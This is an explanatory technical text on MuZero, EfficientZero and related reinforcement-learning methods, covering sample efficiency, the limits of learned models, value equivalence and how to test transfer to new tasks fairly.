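Reanalyze searches stored positions again. The network has improved since the first search, so the new search usually finds a better policy. The recorded observations and rewards remain correct because they came from the real game.

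The new policies served as targets in 80% of the updates. For the value targets, Reanalyze used a recent copy of the network and added up five recorded rewards instead of ten, because those rewards reflect the choices of an older policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues also cut the weight of the value loss to a quarter, to keep the network from memorising values in data it saw repeatedly.

According to the paper, Reanalyze drew each position 2.0 times on average, compared with 0.1 times in the standard run. The published totals imply higher figures. A million training steps with 1,024 positions each make about a billion draws. Reanalyze had 50 million steps of play, so it drew each about 20 times, while the standard run had 5 billion and drew each about 0.2 times. By either count, Reanalyze drew each position at least 20 times as often.

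Reanalyze cut experience by 99% but may have saved hardly any computing. The standard run needed 5 billion searches to play its games. The Reanalyze run needed only 50 million searches to play its 50 million steps, but replacing the policy in 80% of about a billion draws took at least 820 million more, or nearly 5 billion if all six positions in each training sample got a new search. Both runs took 12 hours, which is consistent with a small saving.

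Its final score was also much lower, with a median of 731% instead of 2,041%. But LASER, the best earlier program trained on 200 million frames, had reached only 431%.

### EfficientZero's three changes

With only 100,000 steps, MuZero performed far below the human tester, even with Reanalyze. Ye and colleagues traced this to three weaknesses, changed MuZero to address each one, and named the result EfficientZero.

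**A consistency loss.** When data is scarce, MuZero's targets for policy, value and reward are noisy and many of the rewards are zero, so the dynamics function g has little to learn from. EfficientZero adds a comparison of two hidden states: the one that g predicts for the next step, ŝ, and the one that the representation function h computes from the next screen image, s. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between them, after both have passed through small extra networks P₁ and P₂:

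l = −cos(P₁(s), P₂(P₁(ŝ)))

Training adjusts only the ŝ side of the comparison, so the prediction moves towards the state that h computed from the real screen. The program applies this loss to each of the five imagined steps. A hidden state in EfficientZero has 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304 numbers, so each comparison carries far more information than a single reward.

The consistency loss limits the freedom of a value-equivalent model, because the hidden state must now also contain information about the screen. Ye and colleagues tested its effect by training a decoder to redraw the screen from hidden states. Without the loss, the decoder could redraw the current screen but not the predicted ones. With it, the decoder could redraw the main features of both.

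**Prediction of total rewards.** In Pong, a player who stands still will miss the ball, but it is hard to predict in exactly which frame the point will be lost. MuZero has to assign the reward to a particular step, and its errors accumulate as the search goes deeper. EfficientZero predicts the discounted sum of the rewards along the path instead, which the researchers call the value prefix:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k

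The search needs only this sum to compute Q. An LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from step to step, processes the hidden states in order and updates the sum. In a test on 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, a network that predicted single rewards had lower error on its training data, but one that predicted the value prefix had much lower error on new data when predicting five steps ahead.

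**Corrected value targets.** If an old, weak policy collected the recorded rewards in a value target, the target understates what the current policy could achieve. EfficientZero uses fewer recorded rewards when the data is older, and runs a new search at the point where they end:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γu_(t+2) + … + γ^(l−1)u_(t+l) + γ^l ν_(t+l)

Here ν is the value from the new search. The number of rewards, l, starts at 5 and falls by one for every 30,000 training steps since the program collected the data, with a minimum of 1. A sequence that is 60,000 training steps old contributes three rewards. In tests on eight games, shortening the sum generally mattered more than the new search.

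Ye and colleagues then removed one change at a time and trained on all 26 games again:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without corrected value targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |

The consistency loss mattered most. When data was plentiful, it also sped up training, while the value prefix helped mainly at the start and the corrected targets were unnecessary. A project that can collect millions of steps may therefore need only the consistency loss.

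### What a score above 100% means after two hours

Ye and colleagues report a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0% for EfficientZero in the text of their results section, but 194.3% and 109.0% in the abstract and tables. The mean and median calculated from their listed scores for individual games match the figures in the tables.

Neither average shows how much the scores varied between games. EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. Its score in Breakout was 1,432%, and without Breakout the mean would fall to about 145%. Results also varied between runs of the same game. In Asterix, the three runs scored 15,031, 18,422 and 43,220 points.

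The human tester had practised each game for about two hours, so 100% is the level of a fairly new player who already knew how balls and ladders behave. MuZero scores far higher with more experience. In the 20-billion-frame run, its median score on the same 26 games was about 2,700%, or 25 times EfficientZero's. MuZero scored 243,401 points in Ms. Pac-Man and 999,977 in Seaquest, while EfficientZero scored 1,281 and 1,100.

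EfficientZero trained for 7 hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours per game. It made 120,000 updates with 256 positions each, so it used every position about 300 times. Playing the game took 100,000 searches, while Reanalyze, which supplied a new policy for 99% of the data, took at least 30 million. Nearly all the searches in such a run are therefore on positions the program has already played.

### EfficientZero V2

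*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the mean score on Atari 100k to 242.8% and the median to 128.6%. It replaced EfficientZero's search with the one from Gumbel AlphaZero. In Atari, V2 samples eight actions and runs 16 simulations, about a third of EfficientZero's 50.

V2 also takes its value targets from the search tree. Each simulation estimates the position's value from the predicted rewards along its path and the predicted value at the end, and V2 averages these estimates. The current network makes all the predictions, so the target includes no rewards from an outdated policy, but it does include any errors in the learned model. V2 therefore uses recorded rewards during the first 40,000 training steps, when the model is still poor, and afterwards for the 20,000 most recent steps in its store, which are not yet out of date.

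The researchers tested this mixture in three Atari games by replacing it with recorded rewards throughout. The score fell from 61,810 to 26,023 in Asterix and from 16,058 to 9,463 in Q*bert, but by only a tenth in Up N Down.

V2 can also control simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. It draws candidate actions from both its policy and a flattened version of that policy, so that the search also considers actions to which the policy gives a low probability. On 20 control tasks with camera images and at most 200,000 steps of experience, it averaged 726 points, compared with 499 for DreamerV3, a leading program that learns a model but acts without a tree search.

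### Rivals without tree search

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program can reach a similar level without planning. The program, BBF, estimates the value of each available action and chooses mainly by that estimate. It makes eight updates per environment step, whereas DQN, DeepMind's first well-known Atari program, made one every four steps.

Such heavy reuse normally makes a network fit its earliest data so closely that it stops learning from new data. To counter this, BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, giving the last layers new random weights and moving the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It keeps the stored experience, so the network can quickly relearn what was useful. Strong weight decay also limits memorisation. Together, these measures let BBF use a much larger network than earlier programs of its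 kind.

Like EfficientZero, BBF trains its network to predict its own future hidden states, using a loss very similar to EfficientZero's consistency loss. BBF's scores dropped substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this loss. The largest of EfficientZero's three gains may therefore come more from better hidden states than from better planning.

In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, BBF had a mean score of 224.7% and a median of 91.7%. EfficientZero V2 scored higher in 16 games and BBF in 10. BBF needs much less compute than the original EfficientZero. It takes 10 hours on half of an Nvidia A100 GPU with a single CPU, or 5 GPU-hours. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on four GPUs and about 512 CPU cores, or 34 GPU-hours.

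"Bigger, Better, Faster" also tests BBF outside the benchmark's usual conditions. Atari 100k covers fewer than half of the available games, and its simulator always carries out the chosen action. BBF did about as well when the simulator repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, but it scored much lower on the 29 games that the benchmark leaves out. Atari 100k scores are therefore likely to overstate how well an algorithm will do on a new task.

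In recent work, improving on BBF took much more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. They measured the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all results, which a single game like Breakout cannot distort. With two updates per step, the ensemble raised the IQM from 84% to 96% but used 8.1 times the GPU-hours. A single network of about the same total size used 14 times as many GPU-hours as BBF and scored 72%.

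Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, identified one reason programs of this type become unstable when they reuse data heavily. When an action earns a reward r, training raises the estimated value of that action, and because the next screen looks almost the same, it raises the action's value there too. The program then uses this inflated value in its next target, which raises the first estimate again. If it replays the same step repeatedly, the value climbs towards r / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, this limit is about 333 times the reward.

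DreamerV3 and its relatives learn a model, often one that can also reconstruct the screen image, and train a policy on play simulated by that model. They then act by following the policy, without searching. *Simulus* (2025) has the best published results among the programs of this type compared here. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reached 110.4% with a single network for all 26 games, and training took about 3.5 hours per game on RTX 4090 graphics cards.

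| Program | Searches when acting | Mean | Median | IQM | GPU-hours per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | 194% | 109% | – | 28 to 34 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | No | 112–125% | 49% | 49–54% | – |
| BBF (2023) | No | 225% | 92% | Above 100% | 5 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Yes | 243% | 129% | – | – |
| Simulus (2025) | No | 165% | 98% | 99% | – |
| Five BBF networks (2026) | No | – | – | 96% | 8.1 times BBF at two updates per step |

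DreamerV3's scores are given as a range because papers quote different sets of its results. The higher figures come from *NASDAQ* (2026). That paper's own program, which does not plan, reached a mean of 93% and a median of 34%.

V2 still has the highest mean and median in this table, more than two years after its release. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) also called V2 the state of the art, but compared its own program only with others that learn a model and do not search. The *Simulus* table likewise leaves out V2 and BBF. A "best score" in such a paper may be the best only within one family of methods.

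### Where the method fails

MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of 10.6 years of play, while the human tester scored 4,753. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, and random play also scores 0.

MuZero fails this way because, until it finds a reward, every recorded reward is 0 and the value targets don't favor any action. A model that predicts 0 everywhere then fits the data perfectly but gives the search no basis for choosing between actions. Only random noise varies the choice of actions, and it rarely produces a long series of correct moves. The training loss can therefore be very low even though the program has learned nothing useful, so the warning sign is a game score that stays at the level of random play.

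MuZero was below the human tester in five other games:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | MuZero, 20 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 |

MuZero did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. Its median score of 2,041% doesn't reflect this, because a median doesn't depend on how bad the worst results are. More experience or a different way of exploring can help in some of the games where MuZero did badly. Ape-X and R2D2, two earlier programs without a learned model, scored 2,500 and 2,061 in Montezuma's Revenge, and both scored more than 1,800 in Venture.

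Atari 100k is poorly suited to finding such failures because its designers chose games that mostly don't need advanced exploration. Freeway is a partial exception, since the player gets a point only after crossing an entire busy road. V2 scored 0 on it. EfficientZero scored 21.8 in all three runs, as did MuZero and each version with one change removed. The identical scores suggest that they all settled on the same simple behaviour, perhaps always moving up, and that none of the three changes caused it.

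In Atari, MuZero's gains from longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations, and its scores fell slightly beyond that. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy without looking ahead. Longer searches may therefore have helped so little partly because the policy had already learned most of what they could find, and not only because the model was inaccurate.

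Search can still help during training even if it adds little to the trained program's score. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man that learned action values directly, without search, and kept the network size and the amount of training the same. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. For a new task, it is worth measuring the trained program's score with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 simulations. If the scores barely differ, the user can leave out most of the search when running the trained program, but this doesn't show that search was unnecessary during training.

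A learned model can also support a strong program without being a good copy of the game. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the finished models of five Dreamer-type programs and trained new policies entirely inside them. They tested these policies in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. With Simulus, the original policy scored 20.8 and the new one −11.6. With STORM, the scores were 18.7 and −21. In the games the models generated, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason.

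The four programs tested on all 26 Atari games showed the same loss in most of them. The researchers suggest that a model only has to be right about situations close to the current policy's play, because fresh data keeps correcting it as the policy changes. Freezing the models earlier in training made DreamerV3 worse but not Simulus, which only partly supports this explanation. The study had one training run per program and did not include MuZero. Still, it shows that a budget should include real experience throughout training, not just enough to build a model at the start.

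### When a learned model is worth its cost

If a fast and exact simulator exists and the program can copy its state mid-game, there is little reason to learn a model and risk its errors. Without such a simulator, whether to learn a model depends on how slow or expensive each environment step is.

A comparison with DQN gives a rough threshold. On the 26 games, DQN reached a median of 96% after 50 million steps, and EfficientZero 109% after 100,000. EfficientZero therefore saved 49.9 million steps and used 28 GPU-hours, or 100,800 GPU-seconds:

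100,800 seconds ÷ 49.9 million steps ≈ 0.002 seconds per step saved

Even if training DQN took no compute, EfficientZero would take less total time whenever an environment step takes more than two milliseconds of GPU time. An Atari step at normal speed lasts 67 milliseconds, and a step on a robot or a live service usually takes longer and can also cause damage. A simulator like the one for Generals.io, which runs tens of millions of frames a second on one GPU, is far below the two-millisecond threshold.

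But most of this saving comes from using each step more intensively, which BBF also does, using about 5 GPU-hours. The case for adding a model and a search therefore depends on how much they improve on BBF, and on Atari 100k, V2's median score is 37 percentage points higher. The advantage should be larger where success depends on working out exact sequences of moves, as in Go, and smaller where quick reactions are enough.

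The amount of computation per decision also matters, especially on a robot with a small computer. In the control task Walker Run, V2 examines 32 imagined states per decision, while TD-MPC2, another program that plans with a learned model, examines 9,216. By the published counts, V2 needs less than 1/700 as many operations per decision as TD-MPC2. Training times were similar, at 2.7 and 3.3 hours per 100,000 training steps on a server with eight GPUs. On 20 control tasks that used direct measurements of the robot's position instead of images, their average scores were nearly equal, at 723 for V2 and 741 for TD-MPC2.

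A short trial can show whether a learning program will find the task's rewards. With two updates per step instead of eight, BBF completes 40,000 environment steps in one hour on half an A100. If it earns some reward in that time, a planner with a learned model has rewards to learn from. If it earns none, MuZero would probably fail as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, and the money is better spent on more frequent rewards, recorded examples of good play or a better method of exploration.

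## Working out what a trained network knows beyond its own task

AlphaZero and MuZero are general algorithms that produce specialised networks. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from scaling the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves, but they trained a separate network for each game. Anyone who hopes to reuse one of these networks needs to know what it has learned besides how to play its own game.

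### Inputs and outputs that do not match

AlphaZero's network receives a position as a stack of *planes*. Each plane is a grid the size of the board that records one kind of fact, such as which squares hold the current player's knights. The stack covers the last eight positions and includes a few facts about the game as a whole.

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
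| Planes for each of eight positions | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| Planes for the game as a whole | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Total input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Move outputs | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |

In chess, each position takes six planes for each side's pieces and two for repetitions. The other seven planes give the player's colour, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. Shogi needs more planes because it has more kinds of piece and lets players put captured pieces back on the board. The outputs cover 73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares in chess, 139 from each of 81 in shogi, and 361 points plus a pass in Go.

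A chess network can't run on a Go position. An engineer could replace its first and last layers and keep the middle ones, and some later networks accept several board sizes, but features learned for knights and castling might not help in Go.

A network trained on one game would need more than inputs of the same shape to evaluate another game. Atari games all supply screen images, so a network trained on Breakout could produce a value for a Pong screen, but nothing in its training would make that value correct.

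### The reward inside the value function

The value of a state depends on a reward and on a policy:

v_π(s) = E_π[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The rewards r come from the task, and the average E_π is over the games that policy π would play from state s. A trained value function stores only the result of this calculation, so a user can't replace the old reward with a new one.

Armageddon chess, a tie-break format, shows the difficulty. The pieces move as usual, but a draw counts as a win for Black. Suppose White has the following chances in two positions:

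| White's chances: win / draw / loss | Value in ordinary chess | Value in Armageddon |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 10% / 90% / 0% | 0.10 | −0.80 |

AlphaZero's value output would be 0.10 for both positions, so no formula could convert it to the Armageddon value. Lc0 outputs separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, which would allow the conversion. But those chances would still be wrong, because they come from games in which White could accept a draw, whereas in Armageddon White has to take risks. The policy has the same fault, because it directs the search towards moves that were good under the old scoring.

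In Armageddon chess, a draw counts as a win for Black. The rules of play given to AlphaZero would still be correct, and a user could easily change the score for a draw. But most simulations stop long before the game ends and use the network's estimate of the outcome, so values learned under the old scoring would still dominate the search. In MuZero, the old reward also shaped the learned model of the game.

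### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal account of models like MuZero's. Their definition uses the *Bellman operator*, which looks one step ahead from a state and adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

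Here the policy π chooses action a, and the environment produces the next state s′. A learned model has its own operator, T̃_π, which uses predicted rewards and predicted next states. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if:

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

The model has to give the right answer only for the policies and functions in these sets. It may be wrong about everything else.

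A simple example is a game set in a room with a door and a lamp. The player can push the door, which opens it permanently, or press a switch, which turns the lamp on or off. The only reward is 1 point for opening the door. The room has four states, since the door may be closed or open and the lamp off or on. Under the best policy, the value is 1 while the door is closed and 0 once it is open, whether the lamp is on or off.

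Now compare the real room with a model that has only two states, "closed" and "open". With a discount of 0.9, one step of lookahead from a closed door gives:

| Action | Real room | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Push the door | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Press the switch | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

Once the door is open, every entry is 0 in both. The model therefore supports perfect planning for the door, although it has merged lamp-on with lamp-off. (The formal definition compares models with the same states, so strictly this is a four-state model in which the switch does nothing.)

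Suppose the user now wants the lamp on. Let w be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. In the dark room, the true value of pressing the switch is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and that of pushing the door is 0. None of the merged model's states records whether the lamp is on, so both actions have the same value in the model, and neither a longer search nor supplying w as the new reward can separate them. The user has to train a new model, though recordings of the old play may be enough if they show the lamp and include some presses of the switch.

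Adding policies and functions to the two sets leaves the model less freedom. With S states and A actions, a table of transition probabilities has SA(S − 1) free numbers, or 24 in this room. Grimm and colleagues proved that matching m independent policies and k independent functions leaves at most:

S(SA − mk)

Two policies are enough to cover both actions in the room, and two functions are enough to describe anything that depends only on the door. This leaves at most 4 × (8 − 4) = 16 free numbers. A direct count gives 8, one for the chance that the lamp is on after each action in each state. With four independent functions, the bound falls to 0, so only the true model remains.

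MuZero's training covers many action sequences and many functions, including each value category and each part of the policy. Grimm and colleagues suggested that this variety might explain its strong results. It would not make the network record whether the lamp is on, however, because all those targets are the same either way. The network could discard that information, but nothing in the training requires it to. Ye and colleagues' decoder test without the consistency loss suggests that such details may survive at the root of the search and disappear further down.

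A model used for a single task benefits from ignoring parts of the environment that are irrelevant to it, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes this as an advantage of the value-equivalence principle. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models that predict the next state as accurately as possible, limiting the capacity of both. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most limited.

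### What a general model costs

A model that serves any later reward needs more data. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that explores without any reward and then has to plan for whatever reward someone chooses. Suppose an environment has S states and A actions, an episode lasts H steps, and the final policy's total reward must be within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed is:

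- for one reward known in advance: SAH² / ε²
- for any reward chosen later: at least S²AH² / ε²

Generality therefore multiplies the work by the number of states, so by 4 in the room with the lamp and by 1,000 in an environment with 1,000 states.

The proof starts with a single state from which each action leads at random to one of many end states. If the rewards at the end states are known, the learner needs to estimate only the average reward for each action. But if the rewards may be anything, two actions that are equally good under one set of rewards can differ under another, so the learner needs nearly the whole list of probabilities for each action. That list grows with the number of states, S. Jin and colleagues put about S such starting states at the ends of a branching path. A later reward could make any of them important, so the learner has to study them all.

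Their exploration method also shows what MuZero's training data lacks. For each state and time step, the method defines a reward given only there and learns a policy for reaching it. It then mixes these policies to collect data from every state the learner can reach with reasonable probability. MuZero's play instead concentrates on whatever leads to its one reward. Even a model that recorded every detail of that play would have little data about other parts of the environment.

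The extra factor of S is avoidable when the later tasks are known in advance. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved that preparing for any reward takes at least about S²AH³ / ε² episodes in environments whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. The best known methods match this bound. If the reward will come from a limited class fixed beforehand, about SAH³ / ε² episodes are enough when ε is below about 1/(SH). For larger ε, a second term in the guarantee, S²AH⁴ / ε, reduces the saving. A project that can list its future tasks should still do so before it collects data.

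These results assume that every state is a separate entry in a table. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, so the formulas don't predict how many chess games a general model would need.

### Why an agent with many goals must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result in the opposite direction: an agent that can reach enough different goals must already contain a model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal as an input, and a goal can be a sequence of up to n steps to achieve in order. Its failure rate δ means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most:

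√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the limit is 0.10 at n = 51 and 0.05 at n = 201. With a failure rate of one half, the limit at n = 51 rises only to 0.14.

Suppose the lamp's switch works 70% of the time. In the proof, the outsider asks the agent to achieve either "the switch works at most k times in the next 100 presses" or "it works more than k times", and to show its choice by its first action. A capable agent chooses the more likely outcome, so as k rises, its choice changes near 70, which reveals the probability that the switch works.

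Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, although every agent failed completely at some goals.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which every state is reachable from every other. A single game of chess doesn't qualify, because captured pieces never return. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments, and to agents that choose at random if their failure rate is below one half.

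A trained MuZero accepts no goal as input and pursues only one reward, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains a full model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need to contain one. But one can use the theorem to test a claim that a planner can reach any goal in its environment, because such a planner's choices must reveal accurate transition probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that the planner uses this information to plan.

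Adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. If two parts of a state always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one causes the other, until someone alters one of them.

### Testing MuZero's model on unfamiliar actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how well MuZero's model works for policies other than the one that produced its data. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They then gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total those actions earned.

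Even for the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were accurate over a few steps but worsened over longer sequences of up to five or ten. In a test of every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more predictable and so produced less varied data.

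He and colleagues also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that came later, which matters because a search can't find a good plan if the model estimates its value too low.

To see how much the model itself contributes to planning, the researchers replaced the value network with random play inside the model. They ran the search either with MuZero's policy as a guide or with equal priors for all actions:

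| Task | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, guided by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, but far below search with the true rules | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Complete failure | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Complete failure | No better than the policy alone |

The policy saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. This causes a serious problem when the model is reused with a new reward, which often calls for actions that the old policy rarely took. Keeping the old policy makes the search neglect those actions, but removing it makes the search rely on the model where its errors are largest.

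The reward stayed the same in these tests, so they measure only the effect of unfamiliar actions. Other researchers have tested new goals directly, for example on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. He and colleagues also studied MuZero without a consistency loss and suggested that models with richer training signals might generalise better.

Before reusing a model, a user can run the same check by comparing its predictions with the real outcomes of a few recorded action sequences that succeed at the new task. If the model predicts only the old reward, the comparison should use that reward, but a good match would not show that the model retains the information needed to predict the new one.

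### Search in new mazes

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran trained MuZero agents with either their learned model or the real simulator. This separated errors in the learned model from errors in the network's policy and values, which could still fail even with a perfect model.

Agents were trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man, and tested on new mazes without further training. With the learned model, search improved the score very slightly up to 125 simulations a move, and beyond that the score dropped sharply. With the real simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would give, and they too had fallen when search reached 3,125 simulations a move.

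The simulator was correct, so the remaining errors came from the policy and the value function. Hamrick and colleagues found stronger evidence of this with breadth-first search, which examines all actions equally instead of following the policy. Performance collapsed even with the real simulator and on the tasks the agents had trained on. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent has five actions, so five simulations of breadth-first search try each action once and choose the one with the best estimated result. This did much worse than following the policy without any search. The values were apparently unreliable for actions the agent rarely took.

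Having exact rules therefore doesn't ensure that AlphaZero will do well on a new task. Its search needs good values or a good policy to guide it, and if those don't transfer, correct rules help only a little. Hamrick and colleagues pointed out that if the values or policy do transfer, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model to generalise at all.

Hamrick and colleagues also trained models to reconstruct the observations, which made the models slightly more accurate but did not change the overall pattern. Capturing more of the environment was not enough to make search effective in new situations.

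### Decoding the hidden states

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined MuZero's hidden states by adding a decoder that turns them back into boards or screens. They used 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. Unlike Ye and colleagues in their decoder test, they trained the decoder together with MuZero, which pushed the hidden states to keep visual detail. The Atari versions were also trained with a consistency loss. An ordinary MuZero might therefore retain less than these networks. The decoder made little overall difference to playing strength.

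The decoded images were clearest for positions from the end of training. When the researchers gave the finished networks positions from the earliest self-play games, the decoded boards had blurry stones in the wrong places, and the Atari images were missing bricks, ghosts or the ball. The networks had trained on games like these early on, but their own play no longer led to such positions. A final network may therefore represent a situation poorly even if it trained on that situation earlier.

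The images also became less accurate as the model predicted further ahead. In the two board games, they stayed clear for the first few steps but were blurred by the twentieth. In Atari, small moving objects were often unclear much sooner. Illegal positions, such as a Gomoku board with a new stone on an occupied point, were blurred too.

Guei and colleagues found that search can compensate for some of these errors. In Go, the average value over 15 or 30 imagined steps was more accurate than a single value, probably because some estimates were too high and others too low. More simulations continued to help in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. If a network misjudges a whole type of position in the same way, more search within that type will not correct the average.

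### Superhuman Go programs in unfamiliar positions

Strong Go programs can make consistent errors of this kind. They search with the exact rules, so the fault lies in the policy and value function, not in a learned model. Self-play produces the positions that two copies of the same program steer towards, but an opponent that plays differently can lead the game to other positions. Researchers have trained opponents to do this. Some of these opponents play poorly by ordinary standards but still beat superhuman Go programs, because the stronger program treats a large group of stones as safe until it is too late to save it, even when a competent amateur can see the danger.

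Guei and colleagues proposed looking for similar weaknesses in MuZero by decoding its hidden states to identify unfamiliar positions and then designing attacks around them. These defeats mean that a high rating in ordinary matches is weak evidence of how well a program handles positions outside its usual play. This matters for reuse because a new task can involve many such positions even when the board and the rules stay the same.

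## Setting up a fair test of transfer

*Transfer* is the effect that training on one task (the source) has on performance or learning speed in a later task (the target). A test of transfer needs two learning curves on the target, one with the earlier training and one without. If a chess network learns a chess variant well through *fine-tuning* (further training on the new task), that alone doesn't show transfer, because a network starting from random weights might have learned the variant just as fast.

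### Measures of transfer

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, described five ways to compare the curves:

- Head start (or "jumpstart"): the difference in score before any training on the target. This is a *zero-shot* test.
- Final performance: the difference in score at the end of training.
- Time to threshold: the experience each network needs to reach a chosen score.
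- Total reward: the area under each learning curve.
- Transfer ratio: the gain in area divided by the area without transfer.

One can also express total reward as *regret*, the reward lost compared with playing at the best possible level from the start. The best possible total is the same for both networks, so they differ by the same amount in regret as in total reward.

These invented curves are for a game in which the best possible score is 100:

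| Millions of frames | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| With transfer | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With transfer, the agent starts 20 points higher but finishes 10 points lower. It reaches 80 points after 6 million frames instead of 10 million. If straight lines join the scores, the areas under the curves are 780 with transfer and 590 without, out of a possible 1,200. Regret is 420 with transfer and 610 without, and the transfer ratio is 190 / 590, or 0.32.

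Taylor and Stone pointed out a weakness in each measure. The head start does not measure later learning, and final performance is hard to measure because it is often unclear whether a network has stopped improving. Time to threshold depends on the threshold. In the example, transfer saves 4 million frames at 80 points but only 2 million at 60, and the transferred network never reaches 90. Total reward depends on the length of the run. If both networks stayed at their final scores, the one trained from scratch would catch up in total reward after another 19 million frames. Adding a constant to every score changes the transfer ratio. In the example, 30 extra points would lower it from 0.32 to 0.20.

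Someone who needs a certain level of play should use time to threshold. Regret is more useful for a robot or a live service, where bad decisions during training cause harm.

### Controls

The main control is a network of the same design and size, trained from scratch on the target with the same search and number of updates per frame. If the transferred network is larger, or keeps training on old data alongside the new, the comparison should also include a from-scratch network with those advantages. For instance, *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) tested both ordinary EfficientZero and a version of its own program without pretraining.

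Both networks need the same amount of tuning. A researcher who tries ten learning rates for the transferred network and one for the other will probably find a benefit even if there is none, because the best of ten noisy results tends to be high. The frames used for tuning also belong in each network's data total.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. EfficientZero's scores in Asterix varied so much between runs that a comparison of single runs could show a large gain by chance. Fine-tuning one pretrained network five times doesn't fully solve this, because that network's pretraining may have gone unusually well or badly.

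The researcher needs a record of every task in the earlier training, including variants of the target. Without one, the researcher cannot tell whether a high score comes from transfer or from earlier practice on the target. Choosing the target tasks in advance and reporting all of them keeps cases of *negative transfer*, where earlier training makes results worse, from being left out of the average.

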